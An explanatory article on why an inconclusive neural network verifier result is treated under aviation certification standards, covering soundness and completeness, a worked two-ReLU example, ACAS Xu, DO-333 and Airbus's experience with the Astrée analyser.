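# Why an inconclusive verifier result counts as a failure in safety-critical certification

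## What a verifier proves and why it sometimes answers "unknown"

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to check how a trained neural network behaves. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, whereas testing checks only the inputs that are sampled. Inputs are usually real numbers, so even a small region contains infinitely many of them, and testing leaves gaps no matter how many samples it uses.

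*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts from a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Nobody can prove quite the same thing about a network that recognises cats, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. Engineers can instead write down narrower properties that the network ought to satisfy and try to prove those.

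A statement of this kind is a *property*. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as an implication:

$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{X}$ is a region of inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of acceptable outputs. For an image classifier, $\mathcal{X}$ might be a small box around one photograph and $\mathcal{Y}$ the outputs that give the correct label the top score. For a network that steers aircraft away from each other, $\mathcal{X}$ might be every situation where an intruder approaches from the left, and $\mathcal{Y}$ the outputs that advise a right turn.

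Given $f$, $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$, a verifier returns one of three answers. "Holds" means it has found a proof. "Violated" means it has found a *counterexample*, a concrete input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output lies outside $\mathcal{Y}$. "Unknown" means it has found neither.

The third answer, "unknown," matters because of certification, the process by which an authority such as an aviation regulator approves a product on evidence that the maker supplies. The verification literature also uses the word more loosely. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses it to mean obtaining a provable guarantee about a network's decision, without involving a regulator. A maker who must show that a property holds can submit a proof, but an "unknown" result gives the maker nothing to submit, even if the property is true. If the component may not rely on anything unproved, it fails whether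 the verifier returns "unknown" or "violated."

### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. Most tools in the field aim for this. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a yearly contest in which research groups run their verifiers on shared problems. One entrant, SobolBox, works by sampling. It spreads test points evenly over the input region, pushes the most extreme ones further by local search, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer fairly labels that answer "high-confidence but unsound", because failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists.

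Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. A sound verifier's usefulness depends on how many true properties it can prove. The ideal is called *complete*, but authors disagree on what that means.

Liu and colleagues themselves give two definitions. In their introduction, a complete algorithm reports that a property holds whenever it does hold. In their second chapter, a complete solver never returns "unknown", and returns "violated" only when the property really is violated. Take a solver that is sound and always finishes. If it meets the second-chapter definition it also meets the introduction's, since on a true property "holds" is the only answer left to it. The converse fails. Imagine a solver that proves every true property and answers "unknown" on every false one. It satisfies the introduction and breaks the later chapter. (Its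 "unknown" would be an odd sort of answer, a refutation with no counterexample attached, because a true property would have got a proof.)

Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the stricter wording. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, stay closer to the looser one, in which a complete method can prove every true statement and so raises no false alarms. A verifier can be complete in this sense and still miss violations, as a program that answered "holds" to everything would. They also treat termination as a separate requirement and observe that practical tools usually give up soundness, completeness or termination to keep the other two.

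Most of the confusion is about termination. A tool that would settle any question if left running for ten thousand years can still return "unknown" if someone stops it sooner. PyRAT's developers, whose tool took third place in the 2025 contest, therefore claim completeness for ReLU networks "given enough time" (ReLU, defined in the next part, is the most common building block of these networks).

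A *complete* verifier proves every true property and refutes every false one, given enough time and memory. An *incomplete* verifier may return "unknown" no matter how long it runs. Even a complete verifier can end a particular run without a result if it runs out of time or memory.

Some solvers return "violated" when they have only shown that their rough estimate of the outputs extends outside $\mathcal{Y}$. Liu and colleagues point out that the property may still hold in that case. Below, such a result counts as "unknown" unless it comes with a counterexample.

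Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, so when two tools disagree, the contest organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation. They run the network on the input that tool supplies, using a standard software package, and accept the claim if and only if the result violates the property. They ignore the output the tool reported. A claim that a property holds for infinitely many inputs can't be checked this quickly.

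### A network with two ReLUs

Most of the networks that people verify consist of layers. Each node in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, call it $h$, and passes it through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\operatorname{relu}(h) = \max(0, h)$$

Weighted sums are easy to reason about, so the difficulty comes from the kink at zero. If $h$ is never negative in the region, the node is active and passes $h$ on. If $h$ is never positive, the node is inactive and outputs 0. If $h$ takes both signs, the node is *unstable*, and no single linear formula describes it over the whole region.

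Take the network

$$y = \operatorname{relu}(x) - \operatorname{relu}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

For positive $x$ the first term is $x$ and the second is 0. For negative $x$ the first term is 0 and the second is $-x$, which the minus sign turns back into $x$. So the network returns its input unchanged. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a two-ReLU network with this behaviour as their running example. Now ask a verifier to prove that

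$$y - x \le 0.3.$$

The property is true with room to spare, since $y - x$ is 0 everywhere. The verifier has only the weights to go on.

The crudest method is *interval* arithmetic, which keeps a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. With $x$ between $-1$ and 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and $y - x$ lies between $-2$ and 2. The method cannot exclude a value of 2, which is more than 0.3, but it has not found an input that causes a violation either, so the answer is "unknown". The bound is loose because intervals do not record how quantities depend on each other. To reach 2, $x$ would have to be 1 inside the first ReLU and $-1$ in the subtraction at the same time.

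The set of values from $-2$ to 2 is an *over-approximation*. It contains every value that $y - x$ can take and many that it cannot. Reasoning from an over-approximation is sound, because if the larger set satisfies the property, the true set does too.

A tighter method keeps the link to $x$. If $h$ ranges from $l$ to $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, the ReLU obeys three linear inequalities:

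$$\operatorname{relu}(h) \ge 0, \qquad \operatorname{relu}(h) \ge h, \qquad \operatorname{relu}(h) \le \frac{u\,(h - l)}{u - l}.$$

Drawn on paper, the three lines enclose a triangle, and the true graph of the ReLU forms two of its sides. Hence the name *triangle relaxation*. In the example both ReLUs have $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the upper line is $(h+1)/2$. To make $y - x$ as large as possible, take the first ReLU at its upper line and the second at its lower ones:

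$$y - x \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - \max(0, -x) - x.$$

The right-hand side equals $(1-x)/2$ for $x \ge 0$ and $(1+x)/2$ for $x < 0$, so its maximum is 0.5, at $x = 0$. This bound is four times tighter than the one from intervals, but it still exceeds 0.3, so the answer is again "unknown". The bound is too loose because, at $x = 0$, the triangle allows the first ReLU to output 0.5, when it really outputs 0.

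Tools that have to be fast often keep only one lower line, $\operatorname{relu}(h) \ge \alpha h$, with a slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the bounds in this form. Here the result is $y - x \le \tfrac12 + (\alpha - \tfrac12)\,x$, whose maximum is 1 if $\alpha = 0$ and 0.5 if $\alpha = \tfrac12$. No choice of $\alpha$ gives a maximum below 0.5. The choice of slope therefore matters, and α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 contest, tunes such slopes by gradient ascent.

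The verifier can now split the region at $x = 0$ and bound each half separately. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first ReLU's input is never negative and the second's is never positive. Both ReLUs are therefore stable, so no triangle relaxation is needed and $y - x$ is exactly $x - 0 - x = 0$. The same reasoning gives 0 on the other half. The maximum over both halves is 0, which is below 0.3, so the property is proved.

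With intervals, a single cut is not enough. On the half from 0 to 1, interval analysis still treats $y$ and $x$ as unrelated numbers between 0 and 1, so it allows a difference of up to 1. On a piece of width $w$ that does not straddle zero, the interval bound is $w$, so eight pieces of width 0.25 are enough.

| Method | Largest value of $y - x$ it allows | Answer for $y - x \le 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
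| Intervals, whole region | 2 | unknown |
| Intervals, cut at 0 | 1 | unknown |
| Triangle, whole region | 0.5 | unknown |
| Intervals, eight pieces | 0.25 | holds |
| Triangle, cut at 0 | 0 | holds |

The answers depend on the threshold as much as on the method. If the designer could accept $y - x \le 0.6$, the triangle relaxation would prove it without any cut. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a somewhat larger network, with two inputs and four ReLUs, and check that the first output is at least as large as the second. The first output can never be negative and the second can never be positive, so very rough bounds suffice. An incomplete method fails to prove a true property when the gap between the true maximum and the threshold is smaller than the amount by which the method overestimates that maximum. Every bound in the table is at or above the true maximum, so none of these methods could have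 proved a false property of the network it describes.

### Where an "unknown" comes from

Every "unknown" in the example came from a loose over-approximation. Meng and colleagues note that the loss of precision accumulates from layer to layer, and the toy network shows how. If we feed its output into a second copy of itself, the combined network still returns its input, so the true value of $y - x$ is still 0, but the triangle relaxation now allows $5/6$ instead of $1/2$. The worst case is at $x = -1/3$, where the relaxation lets the first copy output 0 instead of $-1/3$ and then lets the second copy turn that 0 into $1/2$. Designers of incomplete verifiers have invented various shapes to slow this accumulation, including zonotopes (symmetric bodies that preserve some of the links between variables) and general polytopes. Tighter shapes usually take more computation.

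The second cause is a limit on time or memory. The verifier stops when it reaches the limit someone has set, even if it hasn't finished, so this kind of "unknown" depends as much on the limit as on the network.

The third is numerical. Suppose the property were $y - x \le 0$, which is true but with no slack. The arithmetic is exact in the toy network, but it generally isn't with weights such as 0.1, which a computer cannot store exactly in binary. A careful verifier rounds each upper bound upwards so that rounding can never produce a false proof, and it may end with a bound of $10^{-16}$. That is above 0, so the verifier cannot prove the property, and it will not find a counterexample because none exists. Further cutting does not help, because the error comes from the arithmetic rather than the triangle.

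Exact fractions would remove the problem, but Katz and colleagues estimate that exact computation is usually at least ten times slower. A large network can need millions of elementary steps, each multiplying and dividing fractions that may grow long. Their own program therefore uses ordinary floating-point numbers. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds $10^{-6}$. They state that this does not guarantee soundness, and a margin well below that size is unreliable in either direction. Rounding in the wrong direction can produce a false proof, which is worse than an "unknown". Much of the literature does not address floating-point error. Liu and colleagues exclude it from their survey, and Meng and colleagues found only a few papers that deal with it.

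The three causes look alike from the outside, and the contest scores them the same. Under the rules Kaulen and colleagues describe, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an "unknown", a timeout or a crash earns 0. A tool would have to be right more than 93.75% of the time to gain from guessing, so the sensible policy is to return "unknown" when it has neither a proof nor a counterexample. But an engineer who has to act on the result needs to know the cause, because each has a different remedy: a tighter method for a loose bound, more time for an expired time limit, and exact arithmetic or a property stated with some slack for a numerical margin.

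### What splitting costs

The cut at $x = 0$ is a small case of *branch and bound*. The verifier first bounds the whole problem with a fast incomplete method. If the bound is tight enough, the verifier stops. Otherwise it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one, splitting again wherever the bound is still too loose, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe this as a common framework for many verifiers, which differ in how they split and bound.

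A verifier can split the input region into smaller boxes, or it can split on an unstable ReLU by treating "active" and "inactive" as separate cases. The two methods coincide in the toy network but differ in general. With interval bounds, splitting the input region takes more and smaller boxes as the slack shrinks: about 200 for $y - x \le 0.01$, while no finite number is enough for $y - x \le 0$. Splitting on ReLUs always terminates. Once the verifier has assigned every ReLU to one side of its kink, the network is linear in that case, and linear programming (the standard technique for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) settles the case exactly. Branch and bound therefore removes the first cause of "unknown" for ReLU networks, at least in theory. This argument doesn't apply to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because they can't be divided into finitely many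 linear pieces.

With $n$ unstable ReLUs, there may be $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. Good tools check only a tiny fraction of them. In the doubled toy network, one cut at $x = 0$ fixes all four ReLUs. In larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the rest. Tools also leave the most computationally demanding work until last. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first simulates the network to look for a counterexample, then tries a rough over-approximation, then a tighter one, and finally exact analysis where possible. It continues until it has a proof or runs out of time.

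Whether some cleverer algorithm could avoid the exponential worst case is a question for complexity theory, and the answer is probably no. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete by translating a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three yes/no variables or their negations, and the task is to find values that make every clause true. A single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

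$$1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\bigr)$$

This is 1 if at least one of the $q$'s is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. If we add up the results for all $n$ clauses, the total equals $n$ for some input exactly when the formula has a solution. So the property "the total always stays below $n$" is true exactly when the formula has no solution. A verifier that settled all such properties quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Nobody knows how to do that, and most computer scientists doubt it can be done.

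The published proof had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to force each input to be close to 0 or 1. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed that the part of the network meant to do this fails, because for a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ it accepts every value between 0 and 1, including $2\varepsilon$. They replaced it with a piece that computes $|x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$, which is 0 only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that a "yes" answer always has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that it can be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of active ReLUs, which can be checked with a single linear program.

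Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. A counterexample can fit on one line. Proving a property means showing that no counterexample exists, which may require accounting for every case, and nobody knows a certificate for this that is always short.

Sälzer and Lange found that the verification problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and a single output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) contains a proof of NP-completeness for networks only four nodes wide, with convex sets of inputs and outputs, where the difficulty comes from depth instead. Capping the number of ReLUs makes the problem more manageable. With at most $k$ of them, there are at most $2^k$ linear programs to solve, and for fixed $k$ the total work grows only polynomially with the size of the network. These results don't show that a given network is hard to verify,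 but they do mean that a complete verifier isn't guaranteed to finish by any particular date. One of the contest's benchmarks uses the construction to encode 100 random 3-SAT formulas as networks, half with solutions and half without, so that the organisers know the right answers in advance and can catch tools with bugs.

### ACAS Xu

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that is related to the equipment all large airliners carry. It takes seven inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. From these it selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second respectively. Its developers computed the best advisories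 in advance and stored them in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size raised concern about the limited memory of certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table. The version that Katz and colleagues studied has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost separation. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs, and all 45 together need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work on such systems included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that for a continuous function like a neural network, even that many cannot rule out a fault between the tested points.

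Their verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear programming with rules for handling ReLUs, and splits a ReLU into cases only after repeated attempts to repair it have failed. They prove in an appendix that the method is sound and complete. They also compared it with general-purpose tools on eight simple test properties, with a four-hour limit. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three within about a second and ran out of time on the other five, which, according to its logs, were the ones where it had to split into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

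Reluplex still sometimes ran out of time on the realistic properties. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when an intruder is distant and much slower than one's own aircraft. The lowest score wins, so this keeps the advisory from scoring badly. Reluplex proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks, using about 110 hours and 1.5 million case splits, and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on a property requiring one particular network never to advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. That property covers every angle and heading and nearly the whole range of distances and speeds. In both cases, a method with a completeness proof returned "unknown", and the designers learned nothing about whether those networks were safe to use.

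Tools have become much faster since, but someone still chooses the time limit. In the 2025 contest, the ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. Kaulen and colleagues explain that this limit keeps the total just under six hours, the most that any benchmark may take.

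## How aviation standards treat a property that has not been proved

A designer must discard every component with an unproved property if a regulator's standard requires it. Otherwise, discarding them is a policy that the designer could relax.

Regulators assess most airborne software under DO-178, a standard issued jointly by the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. The 1992 version, DO-178B, was the main basis on which authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada approved commercial airborne software, according to *Relation to safety standards*, a web page by AbsInt, which sells the Astrée analyser discussed below. DO-178C replaced it in 2011.

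DO-178 lists objectives rather than prescribing how to write software. One objective is to show that the source code complies with the requirements. The maker has to supply evidence for each objective, and under DO-178B that evidence came from reviews, analyses and tests. DO-178C has companion documents, including DO-333 on formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include neural network verification, and DO-330 on the qualification of software tools.

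### What DO-333 demands of an analysis

DO-333 accepts an analysis as formal only if it is sound. AbsInt quotes the standard's definition of a sound method as one that "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true." *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, written in 2010 by Brown, Delseny and other members of the group drafting the standard, describes an earlier draft in which a sound method never asserts a property that "may not be true". Read literally, the draft is stricter, because it rules out guessing even when the guess is correct. The difference is small in practice, because a method that guesses will eventually assert something false.

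Under either wording, SobolBox, the sampling tool from the 2025 contest, is not a formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot (2013) write in *Testing or Formal Verification* that DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. A maker could presumably present sampling results as tests, but not as proofs.

Soundness is one of three conditions the 2010 draft places on a method. The other two are that the method's notation has a precise mathematical meaning and that the maker justifies every assumption behind the analysis, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. The draft does not require the method to reach an answer, and the drafters knew that methods sometimes don't. Brown and colleagues mention that a proof is sometimes impossible to construct, and that a model checker, a program that explores every behaviour of a system, may be unable to decide a property if the model is too large. They don't say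 whether either outcome counts as a pass or a failure.

The word "complete" does appear, but with other meanings. One objective calls for a complete set of requirements, in which someone has specified the required output for every input condition and the input conditions that lead to every output. A proof covers every execution, but only for the requirements someone wrote down, so this objective guards against omissions. DO-178's general objectives also call for means of verification that are "technically correct and complete", in AbsInt's summary. This phrase more naturally applies to everything the maker used to satisfy the objectives, taken together, than to each verifier, so a maker whose verifier returned "unknown" can satisfy the objective by some other means.

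Requiring completeness would also have made little sense for ordinary programs. DO-333 recognises three families of formal analysis: deductive methods such as theorem proving, model checking, and abstract interpretation, which reasons from over-approximations much as the interval and triangle methods do. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller worked through one example of each on a flight guidance system to show what evidence it could produce. But no automatic tool can settle every question about every program. Cousot (2007), who helped to found abstract interpretation, therefore advises in a lecture slide always requiring soundness and accepting that undecidability rules out completeness. A standard that required both would have excluded a family of tools that DO-333 expressly admits.

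ReLU networks are an easier case because branch and bound can prove or disprove any property in finite time when linear inequalities describe the input region and the acceptable outputs. A standard for such networks could therefore require a complete verifier, though it would still have to address time limits.

### Why a missed error is worse than a needless alarm

A sound method can still have a buggy implementation, so DO-178 includes tool qualification, in which a maker shows that a tool deserves the trust placed in it. *On the Adoption of Model Checking in Safety-Related Software Industry* (Fantechi and Gnesi, 2011) explains that DO-178B sorted tools into two classes. Development tools, such as compilers, produce part of the software and can introduce errors into it. Verification tools can't introduce errors but may fail to detect them.

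A neural network verifier fits the description of a verification tool. If it wrongly reports "holds", the maker submits the proof, takes credit for it and may drop the tests that would have exposed the fault. The fault can then reach an aircraft. If it reports "unknown" for a true property, the maker has to do more work or give up a good component, which can be expensive, but nobody has relied on a false result.

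The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing here because which one is dangerous depends on the tool. Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, points out that a "positive" is bad news from a defect finder, so the dangerous mistake is a false negative, but good news from a tool that measures test coverage, so the dangerous mistake there is a false positive. A verifier's wrong "holds" could be called either, depending on whether one thinks of the tool as finding faults or proving their absence.

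To qualify a verification tool under DO-178B, a maker had to show that it met its operational requirements in normal conditions. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, Souyris, Wiels and colleagues explain that engineers do this by assembling representative cases and checking that the tool gives the expected result on each. Three of the tools Airbus used had qualified: Caveat, which proves properties of C functions; aiT, which bounds a program's running time; and Stackanalyzer, which bounds its use of stack memory.

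An "unknown" could be a problem at this stage if the tool's stated requirements included proving a certain class of properties and the tool failed to prove one in a representative case. But the maker would have chosen to make that promise about the tool.

DO-330 now gives guidance on assembling a qualification package. Formal tools had rarely gone through qualification, so NASA commissioned trial runs on a model checker and an abstract-interpretation engine between 2014 and 2016. NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT* describes the study. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) investigated a possible shortcut in which the tool writes out its proof as a certificate, a separate program checks the certificate, and the maker qualifies the checker instead of the tool. An "unknown" result comes with no certificate, so it could not earn credit under this scheme even by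 accident.

### No credit, an open objective or a rejected component

If a verifier returns "unknown" on a required property, the maker might simply get no credit for the analysis, the objective might stay open until other evidence closes it, or someone might reject the component. People tend to confuse these outcomes, but the standards support them to very different degrees.

The least controversial consequence of an inconclusive result is the loss of certification credit, which means that the authority does not accept the result as evidence towards an objective. Souyris and colleagues distinguish techniques used to obtain credit from those engineers use only for debugging. A debugging tool can be useful even if it is often inconclusive, but an "unknown" result cannot receive credit because it establishes nothing.

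The texts also support leaving the objective open. DO-178 requires a coverage analysis to establish that verification evidence exists for every requirement. Moy and Ledinot note that this applies to proofs as well as tests. A requirement whose only verification result is "unknown" would not pass, but it could if it also had adequate evidence of another permitted kind.

The objective is the same whichever method the maker tries. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) says that using formal methods to verify executable code, the form of the program that runs on the aircraft's computer, does not change the objectives for its verification. The paper comes from a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE and has no regulatory authority. DO-333 also lets a maker use formal methods for a few objectives and conventional evidence for the rest.

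Two provisions deal directly with formal arguments that fall short. Under the 2010 draft, a maker who cannot demonstrate that the set of requirements is complete must instead use structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The other provision, in DO-333, assigns the search for extraneous code, meaning code that no requirement accounts for, to review or to analysis "other than formal". Moy and Ledinot explain that, because of a limit from computability theory, a formal tool would either raise too many false alarms to be usable or miss some extraneous code and so be unsound. Under both provisions, the maker uses another method and the product is not rejected.

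Dassault-Aviation's work on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets shows how other evidence can establish properties that one tool leaves unproved. The engineers had a few hundred assertions that had to hold even with abnormal inputs. An abstract-interpretation tool proved about 85% of them, and deductive methods proved the rest. If Dassault had treated everything the first tool left unproved as false, it would have rejected software in which every assertion was provable. Both methods took effort, and Moy and Ledinot put the initial setup at roughly one person-month, including the search for extra assertions to make the analysis conclusive.

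Neither Brown and colleagues' account of the 2010 draft nor the accounts of the published DO-333 by AbsInt and by Moy and Ledinot describe a clause that equates "unknown" with failure. Automatically rejecting an "unknown" result is a designer's policy.

Rejecting a component when the verifier can't prove a property can be a sensible policy, because sometimes only a proof will satisfy the objective. Brown and colleagues observe that a finite set of test cases cannot in general verify a requirement containing "always" or "never". If the verifier can't prove such a requirement, the maker can try a better verifier, find a proof by hand, change the component, or ask the authority to accept weaker evidence. If none of these works, the maker can't show compliance, and the component stays off the aircraft. The rejection rule would also keep it off, but without waiting for the maker to try the alternatives.

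### How Airbus dealt with Astrée's alarms

Airbus met the same problem in ordinary software. According to Mauborgne's lecture slides, *ASTRÉE*, the company was planning a large new aircraft in 2001 with much more software than before, and the cost of testing was a concern. Bug-finding tools existed, but engineers had to inspect their false alarms.

Astrée is an abstract-interpretation tool that tries to prove that a C program can never have a run-time error, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of an array. It computes an over-approximation of the values each variable can take and raises an alarm wherever those values would allow an error. An alarm therefore corresponds to an "unknown" result.

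Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2007), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, describe how they made the tool precise enough to use. They began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could, in principle, treat every alarm as false. An earlier version of the tool raised 1,200 false alarms on the main program in their experiments, which had 132,000 lines of code. A compiler that uses such an analysis to remove unnecessary checks can tolerate a high rate, since it can leave 5 to 15% of them in place and still produce a faster program. But for verification, they estimated, a 5% rate on a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual proof.

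They added better approximations. Some, called octagons, bound the sum and difference of two variables and so preserve part of the link between them. Others, shaped like ellipses, suit the digital filters in control software. The count fell to 11, or to 3 on some versions of the program.

Delmas and Souyris report in *Astrée* that when Airbus engineers used the tool themselves on a control program of about 200,000 lines, each analysis took about six hours.

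| Analysis of the Airbus program | Alarms |
|---|---|
| First run | 467 |
| After a new setting for loops | 327 |
| After splitting an interpolation function into cases | 11 |
| At the end | 0 |

The first 140 alarms to be eliminated came from a short routine that the program used many times. In one place its input ranged from about −5,000 to 6,700, and Astrée computed an output range 200 times wider. The program then passed that output to another copy of the routine, where the range grew to the largest numbers the computer could represent. The range also grew when the toy network fed a second copy of itself, but by far less. Astrée's user could not fix this, but its developers traced the growth to widening, a step that stretches a growing range so that the analysis of a loop will finish, and they supplied an option to widen less often.

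The next batch of alarms came from a function that interpolates between entries in a table and divides by the gap between two neighbouring entries. The entries were all more than 1 apart, so the gap could not be zero, but Astrée had merged the positions in the table and computed a range of 0 to 45 for the gap. An engineer added instructions to analyse each position separately, which removed these alarms and many others later in the program. The same remedy worked for the toy network.

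At least one of the last 11 alarms was genuine. The program checked that two hardware registers each held at least 25 and then divided by their sum. The check does not make the division safe, because hardware can change a register at any moment and the division reads both registers again. This is presumably why Delmas and Souyris call the alarm obviously not false. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by Souyris and Delmas, gives the same counts for what is apparently the same program, but describes a different genuine alarm. In that case the program stored a constant too large for its type, and the C standard leaves the result up to the compiler. An engineer might easily have dismissed the last few alarms as products of the approximation, since 456 others had already turned out to be.

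Airbus required every alarm to disappear under a more precise analysis. If it did not, the user had to prove that the error was impossible in the program's real environment. An alarm stayed open until one of these strict conditions was met. Neither paper mentions Airbus discarding a program because of an unresolved alarm.

In theory, manual proof would have been enough, since a program whose alarms are all false has no run-time errors. But Souyris and Delmas call zero false alarms mandatory "for industrial reasons", because checking alarms by hand is slow and people make mistakes. On another program, which formatted data, the engineers kept working on an alarm after establishing by hand that it was false. The program added an offset of at most 341 to a starting index of at most 1,117. Astrée therefore computed an upper bound of 1,458 for the sum, well past the end of the meaningful data at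 1,118. The largest offset never occurred with the largest starting index, but the analysis had not preserved that relationship. Splitting into cases was not enough this time, and the alarm disappeared only after the developers improved how Astrée combines intervals with octagons.

A single unresolved alarm can also undermine other results. Suppose $X$ lies between 0 and 10 and a program computes $1/X$ on two successive lines. Astrée raises an alarm on the first line. After that line, the analysis keeps only the executions that did not fail, so $X$ lies between 1 and 10 and the second line gets no alarm. The second line's result therefore depends on someone resolving the first alarm. Neural network verifiers usually check properties separately, so an "unknown" for one property does not weaken the proof of another.

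Later work still aimed for zero false alarms. Delmas also coordinated AstréeA, a project to extend the analyser to programs whose processes interact, and he linked its industrial use to reaching that goal.

This is good evidence of how a careful manufacturer handles inconclusive results, but weaker evidence of what a regulator requires. When Souyris and colleagues described Airbus's tools, the company was still validating proofs that software is free of run-time errors for future use, and Astrée was not on their list of qualified tools. In 2013, according to Moy and Ledinot, Airbus still did not regard such proofs as an alternative to testing.

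The qualified tool aiT is a closer precedent for certification credit. It computes an upper bound on a program's longest running time. If the bound is within the time allowed, the maker has evidence that the program will meet its deadline. If the bound exceeds that time, the program may be too slow or the bound may be too loose, and the maker has to find out which.

### Learned components

Regulators and industry bodies have started to write separate material for machine learning. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published more than one issue of a concept paper and has moved on to rulemaking proposals. It also took part in ForMuLA and MLEAP, two studies of how to evaluate learned components. SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on a joint process standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. DO-333 does not determine how any of these efforts will treat an inconclusive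 proof, so a designer of a learned component can use it as a precedent but cannot assume they will follow it.

The precedent fits neural networks imperfectly because DO-178 relies heavily on the development process. Souyris and colleagues explain that conventional verification cannot prove that software is free of errors, so the authority bases its confidence on how the maker developed it. Engineers refine high-level requirements into low-level ones and write code from those, and reviewers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Reviewers cannot trace the weights of a trained ReLU network this way, because it may have many thousands of them and nobody wrote a requirement for any one. Souyris and colleagues contrast this process-based assurance with product-based assurance, which rests on showing that the finished software has the required properties. Certification of a network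 has to rely more on product-based assurance, which makes a missing proof more serious.

Reluplex proved the ACAS Xu property about distant, slow intruders for most of the networks, but even where the proof succeeded, the maker would have more to show. By DO-333's logic, the maker would have to justify the input ranges and show that the formula is a conservative version of the written requirement. The maker would also have to show that the property still holds in the code on the aircraft, where the arithmetic may round differently than in the network the verifier analysed. The property also covers only some encounters, while a complete set of requirements would have to specify the right output for all of them. The ACAS Xu lookup table already assigns an advisory to every encounter, so some designs take agreement with the table as the requirement.

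Closing an open objective is also harder for a neural network. The Airbus engineers could trace an alarm back through named variables to the routine that caused it, then tell the analyser what to do there. A network has no named routines to inspect. Its designer can allow more time, switch to a tighter method or retrain the network, but the kind of manual argument Airbus accepted as a last resort is rarely practical with 300 ReLUs. Tests could add confidence but would not prove the property. DO-333's approach would leave the requirement open for the four ACAS Xu networks on which Reluplex timed out. A designer who discarded those networks at that point would be applying a stricter rule than the standard contains.

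## Why completeness adds no safety when every "unknown" is rejected

Some researchers write as if the stricter rule already applied. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues state that such networks "cannot be certified for use on aircraft" unless engineers can exhaustively verify them to be safe.

Suppose a designer deploys a component only if a verifier has proved the required property. A complete verifier may need hours where an incomplete one needs seconds. Under this rule, the extra computing time adds no safety, but it lets the designer keep good components that would otherwise be rejected.

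### The accepted set

Consider a fixed collection $D$ of candidate designs and one required property. Let $S$ be the set of designs in $D$ that satisfy the property (nobody knows beforehand which these are), and let $A$ be the set for which the verifier returns "holds". Under the rejection rule, the designer deploys exactly the designs in $A$.

If the verifier is sound, $A \subseteq S$. A violating design lies outside $S$, so it cannot be in $A$:

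$$A \cap (D \setminus S) = \varnothing.$$

The safety claim is only that $A \subseteq S$, which doesn't depend on completeness. Completeness adds the reverse inclusion, $S \subseteq A$. A sound and complete verifier with enough time and memory therefore has $A = S$, while an incomplete one accepts everything in $S$ except the false alarms. If the designer replaces the incomplete verifier with the complete one, the newly deployed designs are exactly those false alarms, all of which satisfy the property.

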